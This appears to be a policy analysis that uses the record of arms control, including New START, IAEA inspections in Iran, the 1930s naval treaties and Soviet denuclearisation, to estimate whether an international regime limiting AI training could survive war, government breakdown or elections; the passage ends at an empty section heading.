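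The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so it would have expired in February 2026 even without a war. Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits while they negotiated a new agreement. Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. The two largest nuclear arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years, as Chatham House points out in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

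Voluntary talks ended much sooner than the treaty did. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion, when the two sides had met only three times under Joe Biden. China held one meeting on nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023 and then declined another, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes both breaks. A dispute over Taiwan could end the US–China dialogue on AI just as easily.

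### The NPT and the Shenzhen statement

The NPT has 191 parties, who meet about every five years to review it and agree on next steps by consensus. They failed to agree in 2015, when the United States blocked a text over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 they failed again, when Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

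The NPT review conference failed for the third time in a row in May 2026. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and did not put the draft forward. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises did work together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

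Early versions had also mentioned keeping human control over nuclear weapons and reducing the risks that new technologies add to them, but negotiators dropped both, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force.

So the NPT's basic rules have survived, but its parties have been unable to agree on how to develop them. Rules on AI could not go as long without revision as a treaty about uranium and plutonium can. Hostility does not always prevent agreement, however. Chatham House recalls that in 1985, when nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to get a consensus text.

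Trump, Xi and Putin made a modest start on new talks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a joint statement, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated the 1985 formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement contained no limits or steps towards them. The five recognised nuclear powers had endorsed the same formula in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. Their formal dialogue, which began in 2010, has produced no tangible results. The most hopeful sign may be that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

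### Nuclear inspectors in Iran

Iran is the best recent test of how bombing affects inspections. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iran has an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Inspectors were already losing access before the bombing. In February 2021, after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran ended the extra inspections it had allowed, and the IAEA lost track of how many uranium-enriching centrifuges Iran was making.

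On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared nuclear material. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors in. They were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

The IAEA itself stopped the inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend its obligations under any circumstances.

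| Period | Facilities that inspectors visited | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June to late August 2025 | None | Israeli and American attacks, then Iran's new law |
| Late August to mid-November 2025 | 7 of the 13 undamaged ones | Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September |
| Mid-November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 5 more of the 13 | Iran ended the Cairo agreement after a critical vote by the IAEA's board |
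| 28 February to May 2026 | None | The United States and Israel attacked again |
| June to November 2026 | Only the Bushehr power plant | The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council |

Inspections had partly recovered within eight months of the first attacks. By 27 February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power station in the early stages of construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had attended talks between the United States and Iran the day before, and technical discussions were due in Vienna the following week. The second round of attacks began on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped inspecting again. Iran has not let inspectors into any bombed site since June 2025.

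The most serious loss is that the IAEA cannot say how much highly enriched uranium Iran has left or where it is. Before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons usually need. Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* suggests that much of it probably survived the June strikes. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The agency therefore asked to go in, but it did not get access.

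Iran says it cannot allow normal inspections while it is under threat. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran refused even to discuss resuming them while Trump was threatening further attacks. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Even small lapses had already caused conflict. In May 2025 two inspectors took some pages describing the inside of the Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna. The IAEA returned the pages and said they held nothing that compromised security, but Iran barred both inspectors.

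Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security predicts this behaviour. An accurate list of what survived the bombing would reassure the IAEA but would also help anyone planning to bomb the rest. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject this argument. They accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry blames the attacks for the country's alleged non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot be the whole explanation, because the board made its finding before the bombing began, but they did end inspections that Iran had been allowing.

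Enforcement has also weakened. When the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the council demanded that Iran stop some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The board referred Iran again in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and the council is unlikely to act because both can veto its resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

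Iran remains bound by the NPT and says it will fully resume its obligations when conditions allow. If inspectors return, they can look for the missing uranium and weigh what they find. A similar gap in inspections would be harder to repair in an AI regime. Inspections in Iran stopped completely for about three months in early 2026. In three months, 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete about 15 training runs of the size that MIRI's treaty would ban. The trained models would fit on a few disks, and counting the chips afterwards would not reveal the runs, because no chips would be missing.

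### Inspectors at the Zaporizhzhia plant

IAEA staff have stayed in place during another war. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest nuclear power station, in March 2022. The IAEA sent a team that September and has kept staff there, near the front line, ever since. All six reactors are shut down, but they still need electricity for cooling.

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant lost all outside power for the 12th time on 13 December 2025 (IAEA's *Update 333*) and for the 15th time on 26 April 2026 (IAEA's *Update 348*, 2026). Emergency diesel generators took over. The IAEA has persuaded both armies to observe local ceasefires near the plant so that engineers could repair power lines. The fifth began on 27 February 2026 (IAEA's *Update 342*, 2026). After another power loss in November, IAEA head Rafael Grossi was negotiating with both sides again (APA's *IAEA holds talks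 with Russia and Ukraine on ceasefire around Zaporizhzhia NPP*, 2026). A week earlier, he had told the IAEA's board that the risks at the plant were still rising.

The difference from Iran probably lies in what the inspectors do. At Zaporizhzhia they mainly monitor safety. A meltdown would harm both sides, and what the inspectors learn about cooling pumps and power lines would help neither army much. In Iran they look for material that could make a bomb, in places that an enemy wants to destroy. An international body that warned warring states about an AI system out of anyone's control might keep its access for the same reason as at Zaporizhzhia, but one that counted chips in military data centres would be in the same position as the inspectors in Iran.

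### Agreements with and without oversight

Individual cases may be unusual, so it helps to look at many agreements together. Wan and colleagues analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, drawn from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. Nearly 40% have no oversight. Some of the others let an independent body check what states declare, some rely on states' own unchecked reports, and some only let parties raise concerns with each other.

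Agreements with independent verification are also concentrated in a short period. Wan and colleagues count 17 new ones in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START. They conclude that verified arms control has been dying out for thirty years.

The count of new agreements somewhat exaggerates the decline, because states that have a working agreement do not need to sign another on the same subject. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the 1990s agreements, still has inspectors. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and classifies agreements by their design, so it cannot show how many survived a war. Still, judging by the dates, states seem to accept outside inspectors only in unusual political conditions, and those conditions do not exist between the great powers today.

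### Fear, trust and military usefulness

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for when verification succeeds. They first say it requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. Later they say the most durable arrangements arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Under the second explanation, adversaries must fear cheating but hardly need to trust each other.

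Fear explains the restraint over gas in Europe and the agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis, but fear alone is not enough. Russia and the United States have had good reason to fear nuclear war since 2022 and still let New START expire. Iran has kept inspectors out because it fears attack.

Trust explains little about the agreements of 1963 and 1972, which enemies signed when they deeply distrusted each other. Trust seems to matter more for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union first accepted regular visits to each other's missile sites in 1987, when relations were improving quickly, and Russia ended such visits after relations had collapsed. Limits that each side could check from a distance depended less on good relations.

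Trager adds a third explanation, that bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier because some powerful states thought other weapons worked better. This made monitoring compliance less important. The explanation fits the battlefields of the Second World War, where soldiers had masks, and Italy's use of gas against Ethiopians who had none. Trager also argues that strong states generally do not accept arms control that would weaken them. This goes too far, since SALT I and the INF Treaty limited weapons that both superpowers valued highly. But it helps explain why the NPT, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, has lasted longer than most limits on those five.

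The promises that survived hostility best usually required little sacrifice, were dangerous to break or were easy to check from outside. A promise not to interfere with a rival's nuclear command systems might be dangerous to break, because a breach could start a nuclear war. A cap on training frontier AI would probably have none of these qualities. Keeping it would mean giving up a great deal, a secret violation might bring a lasting advantage, and satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. An agreement that let the United States and China keep their lead while stopping everyone else would follow the NPT's pattern and might last longer, but it would leave the most capable developers unrestrained.

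### How much the record can prove

Since 1899, only the two world wars have set most of the great powers against each other. Promises not to use poison gas failed in the first and mostly held between the European enemies in the second. The naval treaties of the 1920s had lapsed before the second war began, so it did not test them. Someone who started with no opinion about the chance that a war would end an agreement could conclude from this one failure and one success, with 90% confidence, only that the chance was between about 14% and 86%.

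Putting this range into the survival formula, with the other starting values unchanged, gives a regime an 84–90% chance of lasting 20 years and a 64–77% chance of lasting 50. The earlier assumption of 80% is near the pessimistic end of the range, but it may still be about right for a regime that depends on inspectors, because the Geneva Protocol had no inspectors to lose.

Selection bias makes the record of arms control look better than it is. Governments usually sign agreements they expect to be able to keep, so the ones that hostility would have destroyed most quickly may never have existed. We know about the Baruch Plan only because it failed so publicly. The Cold War cases also come from a rivalry whose two main parties never openly fought each other. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in war, there would have been no 1963 test ban to count as a success.

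No great powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no case of an agreement surviving one. In every case here, the main parties to the agreement still had working governments when they decided whether to keep it. After a large nuclear exchange, the governments of one or more main parties might no longer exist.

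## How arms control has fared when governments fell or changed

Governments can also disappear without a war. The Soviet Union was a party to all the main nuclear treaties when it dissolved in December 1991. More often, the state survives and new rulers inherit treaties they may not want. The clearest failures of this kind were in Japan and Germany in the 1930s.

### Japan's exit from the naval treaties

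The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the five leading naval powers. For every five tons that the United States and Britain could each keep, Japan could keep three. The parties scrapped ships as the treaty required and cut their naval budgets, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers and other smaller warships.

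Japan's civilian governments wanted these treaties because they expected to lose an arms race against the United States. Many admirals opposed them because they believed Japan needed a fleet at least 70% as strong as America's to win a war in the Pacific. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, used Japanese naval records to trace this opposition through the 1920s. It was strongest on the Naval General Staff, while the leaders of the Navy Ministry favoured arms limits. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* shows the navy minister and the chief of the Naval General Staff on opposite sides by 1930.

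The London treaty allowed Japan almost 70% of American strength in smaller warships, but little more than 60% in the heavy cruisers that the admirals cared about most. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get it approved. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year. Army officers seized Manchuria in 1931 without the cabinet's permission. In May 1932 naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had attacked the London treaty while in opposition. No party leader headed a Japanese government again until after the Second World War.

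Opponents of the Washington treaty drove its supporters out of influential posts in the Japanese navy, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty. US Secretary of State Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, pointed out that the limits would apply for two more years and offered to negotiate in the meantime. Japan demanded a fleet as large as those of the United States and Britain. When the two countries refused, the Japanese delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936.

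Japan therefore left lawfully and with plenty of warning. Its political breakdown was only part of the cause. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that American and British leaders no longer put their prestige behind the talks, and that building warships had come to look like a way out of the Depression. A democratic Japan might have left too, since many Japanese resented the unequal ratio. But civilian politicians had twice overruled the admirals to accept a treaty, and by 1936 no politician dared to do so again.

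Japan walked out before its political breakdown had reached its worst point. The largest attempted coup, in which soldiers occupied central Tokyo, came six weeks later. A global AI regime could likewise lose a member while foreign governments were still arguing about whether that country's political system had failed.

### Germany's exit in 1933

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or military aircraft. Germany was trying to loosen these limits at the Geneva Disarmament Conference when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. On 14 October he pulled Germany out of both the conference and the League of Nations. The last terms Germany was offered would have let its army grow to 200,000 men but not rearm straight away, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Germany Quits League and Arms Conference*.

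*The Ambassador in Germany (Dodd) to the Secretary of State* records the American ambassador's view that Hitler had planned the exit, partly for domestic reasons. The economy had not improved as promised and some Nazis were dissatisfied. Dodd thought leaving the conference was a dramatic step that would unite the country with little immediate danger. Hitler held a referendum on it in November, and more than 95% of voters approved, according to official figures cited in German History in Documents and Images' *Foreign Minister Konstantin von Neurath Justifies Germany's Withdrawal*. Germany was a one-party state by then, so the figure is poor evidence of what people thought.

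But Dodd also told Washington that every German government since 1919 had wanted to revise the treaty. During the 1920s, while Germany was a democracy, its army secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018) attributes much of the public support for illegal rearmament to resentment of limits that applied only to Germany. The dictatorship sped up violations that had already begun, then broke the treaty openly by bringing back conscription in 1935. The German case is also a weak guide to agreements that states join freely, because the victors of the First World War had imposed this one.

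### The Soviet coup attempt

On 31 July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which required each to cut its deployed long-range warheads from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. Less than three weeks later, Soviet hard-liners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev for three days at his holiday house in Foros, Crimea. They cut off his communications and those of the officers who carried the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch.

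At first, American officials did not know whether Gorbachev, the plotters or the General Staff controlled the arsenal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, later told an Italian newspaper that he had been in complete control and had blocked the politicians out of the system, The Moscow Times reported. If so, the weapons were safe from the plotters only because one general had taken them from everyone with the legal authority to use them. Gorbachev discussed the danger with US senator Sam Nunn on 2 September but did not reassure him, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

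The coup attempt failed, and the fear it caused led to one of the fastest nuclear arms reductions in history. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the attempt convinced President George H. W. Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, and he challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar cuts. Bush and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further cuts the following January. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018).

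These were parallel promises with no treaty and no inspectors. They were also fairly easy to keep. The American military's own study had found that nuclear artillery shells were expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete, which nobody has said of frontier AI.

### The warheads outside Russia

When the Soviet Union dissolved, it left long-range nuclear warheads in three new countries besides Russia. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* estimates that there were 1,900 in Ukraine, 1,410 in Kazakhstan and 100 in Belarus. There were at least 3,000 tactical warheads as well. In December 1991 the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, calculated that if the Soviet authorities kept control of 99% of their 25,000 to 30,000 weapons, they could still lose as many as 250, but none is known to have gone missing.

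In May 1992 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol with the United States. All four took on the Soviet Union's obligations under START, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also committed to joining the NPT without nuclear weapons. Russia had already collected most of the Soviet tactical warheads and reportedly had all of them by the end of the year.

Ukraine was the hardest case. The missiles stood on its territory, but it never gained operational control over them. Many Ukrainian officials wanted to keep some as protection against Russia. In November 1993 the parliament agreed to give up only 42% of the warheads, and only in return for money and security assurances. The United States and Russia rejected these terms and then offered better ones. Russia would turn uranium from the warheads into fuel for Ukrainian power stations, the United States would help pay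 for dismantling, and both would give security assurances. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* show that Ukraine bargained hard for a deal that suited it. Ukraine received $1 billion in compensation and other help, according to RFE/RL's *Inside The Program To Dismantle Ukraine's Nuclear Weapons*.

START came into force in December 1994, more than three years after it was signed. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had twice threatened to keep some. He let the last ones go during a constitutional crisis in which he extended his term and replaced the parliament. The treaty survived both the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had originally signed it, and the breakdown of democracy in Belarus, which had become a party to it.

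*Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) gives much of the credit to the American programme created by Nunn and another senator, Richard Lugar. It spent $400 million in its first year on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. But Russia had strong motives of its own, because it wanted to be the only nuclear power among the Soviet successor states. Yeltsin even told the Americans that Russia might secretly disable the missiles in the other three countries by swapping a small part during maintenance. A 1994 Russian memo argued that the warheads in Ukraine would become dangerous after 12 years anyway, and that Ukraine would then pay to get rid of them.

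The programme also involved a trade-off between transparency and security. In 1992 the head of Russian foreign intelligence warned Yeltsin that the Americans planned to make a full inventory of Russia's nuclear weapons and bring them under American control. Russia accepted the help partly because it was poor. In July 1993 staff at its two main nuclear weapons laboratories went unpaid.

Smaller items were harder to protect than warheads. In December 1994, Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague. The security assurances given to Ukraine also failed when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. This gives any government asked to give up a powerful technology a reason to doubt such promises.

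### South Africa and Syria

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered engineers to dismantle them while the white minority still ruled. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993, a year before the election that brought Nelson Mandela to power.

De Klerk said that the end of the Cold War and the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola had made the bombs unnecessary. Many observers suspect that he also did not want Mandela's party, the African National Congress, to inherit them. If they are right, an approaching change of government made disarmament more likely. IAEA inspectors then had to check whether any bomb material was missing, although officials had destroyed many of the programme's documents. The inspectors used years of operating records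 from the enrichment plant to calculate how much uranium it should have produced, and found no evidence of a hidden stock.

Syria gave up chemical weapons during a civil war. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then worked out a plan with Washington for President Bashar al-Assad to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender his stocks. Within about a month, inspectors from the convention's permanent body had reached 21 of the 23 sites Syria had declared, and the other two were too dangerous to visit. By June 2014 ships had taken away the last of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

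Assad had not declared all of his chemical weapons programme. International investigators found that his forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so removing it all from the country was never practical. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors back. The inspectors suspected that more than 100 sites had been part of the programme, several times the number Assad had declared.

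| Case | Who held the weapons | Who wanted the deal | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922–36 | The navy | Civilian cabinets and some admirals | Each country, though all saved money on new ships |
| Germany, 1919–33 | The army | The victors of the First World War | Germany |
| Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, 1991–96 | Local forces, but Moscow kept the launch codes | The United States and Russia, and the three countries at a price | Mainly the United States |
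| South Africa, 1989–93 | The government | The same government | South Africa |
| Syria, 2013–14 | The government | The United States and Russia, and Assad only under threat | The United States and other foreign governments |

The agreements worked best where the people who physically controlled the weapons wanted to give them up or could not use them. Japan's admirals could use their ships, and most came to see the naval treaty as an obstacle. Assad's forces still had a use for chemical weapons, so he surrendered only what he had to and kept some.

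Iran's 1979 revolution is a mixed case. The new rulers took Iran out of the Central Treaty Organization, a Western-backed alliance, but stayed in the NPT, which the Shah had joined. They later built enrichment plants in secret. If Iran's NPT membership and START count as survivors, and the naval treaties and the Versailles limits as failures, breakdown ended two of four agreements. The same calculation used for war puts the chance of a breakdown ending an agreement between about 19% and 81%, with 90% confidence. If the other starting values in the survival formula stay the same, a regime would have a 72–87% chance of lasting 20 years. These four cases are well known partly because they are dramatic, so even a range as wide as 19–81% may be misleading.

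### Whether democracies keep their promises better

If democracies keep their commitments more reliably than autocracies, their breakdown would make treaties less reliable even if no new ruler ever abandoned one. One reason to think they do is audience costs, James Fearon's term for the political damage leaders suffer at home when they back out of a public commitment. Fearon argued in 1994 that elected leaders suffer more of it because voters can remove them. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz, Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of a dispute. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied real crises and found that leaders usually avoid such clear commitments, and that voters care more about results than about consistency.

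Brett Ashley Leeds found that states honoured their military alliances about three-quarters of the time when war came between 1816 and 1944. States were more likely to break these commitments if they were autocracies or great powers, or if their political institutions had changed since they signed. In a later study of peacetime alliances, Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that alliances often ended when a new leader with different supporters took power in an autocracy, but that such changes made much less difference in a democracy.

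In a 2002 study, Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff explained why democracies might sign more agreements. Voters cannot easily tell whether a weak economy is their government's fault. If the government has signed a trade agreement, foreign partners will complain loudly when it breaks the rules, so their silence helps a leader who follows the rules get re-elected. Data on trade agreements since the early 1950s fitted the prediction that democracies sign more of them.

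Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch, by contrast, found that democracies were less reliable allies in war, and suggested that changing majorities make their policies less stable. None of these studies is about arms control. Leeds's result on institutional change probably matters most for AI, because a global regime would have to survive such change. Her result on great powers is also discouraging, since the regime would depend on at least two of them.

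### When states leave international organisations

Governments rarely leave international organisations formally. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) used news reports and archives to identify 488 exits, including suspensions, across 534 organisations since 1914. Only 387 were voluntary, or three to four a year worldwide. Governments carried out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. A state was more likely to leave when its policies had moved away from those of other members or when it was losing power relative to them. Populist and nationalist governments were not consistently more likely to leave.

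These figures measure membership, not compliance, so they miss governments that stayed in an organisation but ignored its rules. Exits also cluster in periods of upheaval. The Axis powers and countries friendly to them left in the late 1930s, and the new communist governments of Eastern Europe left around 1950. A low average exit rate therefore gives little assurance that a regime would last through such a period.

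Suspending a country from an international body after a coup can lead it to leave altogether. After soldiers took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, West Africa's regional bloc suspended all three, and they then left it to form their own alliance. A global AI regulator that suspended a member after a coup would uphold its principles, but its inspectors might lose access to that country's data centres.

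Most organisations survive a member's departure, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, but the risk of collapse rises when a founding member leaves. The United States and China would almost certainly be founders of an AI regime. Other states sometimes follow a powerful member out. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries did so within five years.

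About half of the states that leave come back, but it can take a long time. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. The 20-year absence did UNESCO limited harm, but if a leading AI power left an agreement limiting AI training for even two years, that could defeat the agreement's purpose.

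### Exits by elected governments

A democracy can end its commitments without breaking down. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Barack Obama made it as a political commitment rather than a treaty because the Senate would not have approved a treaty. Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran kept to them for about another year, then began to exceed them. A treaty would have been only somewhat safer. The Senate had approved the 1972 treaty on missile defence, but George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 by giving six months' notice.

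In January 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think the list looks more drastic than it is. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and the list includes only a handful of them. Some entries, such as the UN University, do not have states as members. The administration kept the American seat in the UN itself, where the United States has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. This suggests that a president would be slower to leave an AI regime in which the United States had special powers. But the list also includes the UN's framework convention on climate change, which the Senate approved in 1992, and the UN's climate science panel, which the new UN panel on AI resembles.

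Ordinary elections could be a greater danger to a regime than war and breakdown together. If, for illustration, each four-year presidential term carried a 10% chance that an elected president would withdraw the United States, the regime would have a 59% chance of getting through five terms. Multiplying that by the 84% from the survival formula gives it about a 50% chance of lasting 20 years.

### Upheaval as an opening for agreement

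Political change in a country can also lead rivals to negotiate. In Vaynman's theory, this happens because outsiders become less sure how the country will behave, whether or not it has really changed. To test the theory, she catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 in *Enemies in Agreement*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 10 points from a deal if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Inspections subtract 2 points but reduce the loss from cheating to 4.

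| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 4 | 5.2 |
| 50% | −5 | 1 |
| 90% | −17 | −4.6 |

A state that is 90% sure its rival would cheat refuses any deal. If upheaval in the rival country lowers that estimate to 50%, a deal with inspections becomes worth the risk. A state that trusts its partner needs no inspections until something makes it less confident. Vaynman calls the first path to inspections "risking" and the second "hedging".

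Her leading example is the INF Treaty of 1987. That year, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Soviet analysts had noted that a scandal and midterm election losses had weakened Reagan. The treaty, with its on-site inspections, fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Gorbachev badly wanted an agreement. The American and Soviet cuts of autumn 1991 fit less well, because they followed a coup attempt but had no inspections.

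Upheaval can also weaken cooperation, as it did in Japan and Germany. In the table, when doubt about a trusted partner rises from 10% to 50%, formal inspections become more attractive, but the best available deal falls in value from 7 points to 1. Upheaval in a member of an AI regime could therefore lead to more formal inspections and less cooperation. New agreements are also uncommon, at fewer than one a year since 1713, so a government could not count on upheaval to produce one when it was needed.

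### If the failing state led the world in AI

The Soviet Union's successors were poor, so the United States could buy their cooperation fairly cheaply. A country that led the world in AI would probably be rich. If its democracy eroded while its economy stayed strong, it would look more like Japan or Germany in the 1930s, with a working state and new rulers who had little need for foreign money.

New rulers would also have more reason to keep AI than the Soviet plotters had to keep nuclear missiles, which were no help in controlling Moscow. Advanced AI could help a new government replace officials who refused to obey, as Davidson and colleagues warn, so plotters might seize it first.

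A collapse in central authority would bring a different danger, which is theft. Each warhead removed from Ukraine left one fewer there to steal, and a thief who took one would still have needed to get past its locks. But a thief could copy a trained model and leave the original in place. By Cheney's arithmetic, keeping control of 99% of the warheads would have been a partial success, whereas one stolen copy of a model could be enough for control to fail. If 20 data centres held copies and each had an independent 95% chance of keeping its copy safe during the crisis, the chance that none would be stolen is only 36%. The thief would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

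If a government fell, other governments might not agree on what they wanted. In 1991, both Washington and Moscow preferred one nuclear successor to the Soviet Union rather than four. If the American government broke down, China might try to save the regulatory regime because it feared an AI system that nobody controlled, or it might use the opportunity to overtake the United States. American leaders would face the same choice if the Communist Party lost its hold on China.

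The last warheads left the three countries almost five years after the Soviet collapse. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability would fall by more than 99% in that time. A limit on training that was strict at the start of the crisis would no longer restrain anyone by the end.

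## Whether a regime could be designed to survive war or breakdown

Most treaties have no provision for what happens to them if their parties go to war. Negotiators of an AI treaty could settle that in advance, and could choose institutions and technical limits that keep working when governments stop cooperating. But a cautious government may refuse to accept a limit that an enemy could not remove during a war.

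### How war affects a treaty in law

In 1817 a British court called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations end with the first act of hostility. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) start instead from the rule that armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, either between enemies or between one of them and a neutral state. The commission, a UN body of legal experts, did not adopt a presumption that treaties continue, because it doubted that existing law supported one. Caflisch, in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, recalls that the main treaty on treaty law, the 1969 Vienna Convention, had mentioned the question but not dealt with it. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles but has not made them binding.

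Under the articles, a court would first look for a clause on war in the treaty itself. If it found none, it would interpret the text in the ordinary way, then consider the treaty's subject, the number of parties, and the scale and length of the war. An annex lists 12 kinds of treaty that probably continue in wartime, including those on borders, human rights and the environment. It also lists the founding treaties of international organisations, but has no separate category for arms control. Legally, an AI agency would therefore probably outlast the start of a war, but limits on AI training might not.

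Each side in a war between great powers could also find a legal reason to suspend the limits. A state defending itself may suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with its defence. An aggressor may not do so for its own benefit, but the Security Council is the main body that would decide who the aggressor is, and the United States, China and Russia have vetoes there. The right of self-defence does not override treaties designed for war, such as the Geneva Conventions. An AI treaty's wartime duties would therefore be harder to suspend legally if the treaty stated which duties they were and kept them separate from the rest.

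A treaty suspended by war can resume afterward. In 1948 the British Foreign Office held that the Second World War had only suspended postal and telegraph conventions between enemies, and that they revived automatically with peace. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy gave each Allied power six months to name the treaties it wanted to revive, according to the International Law Commission.

### The American reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

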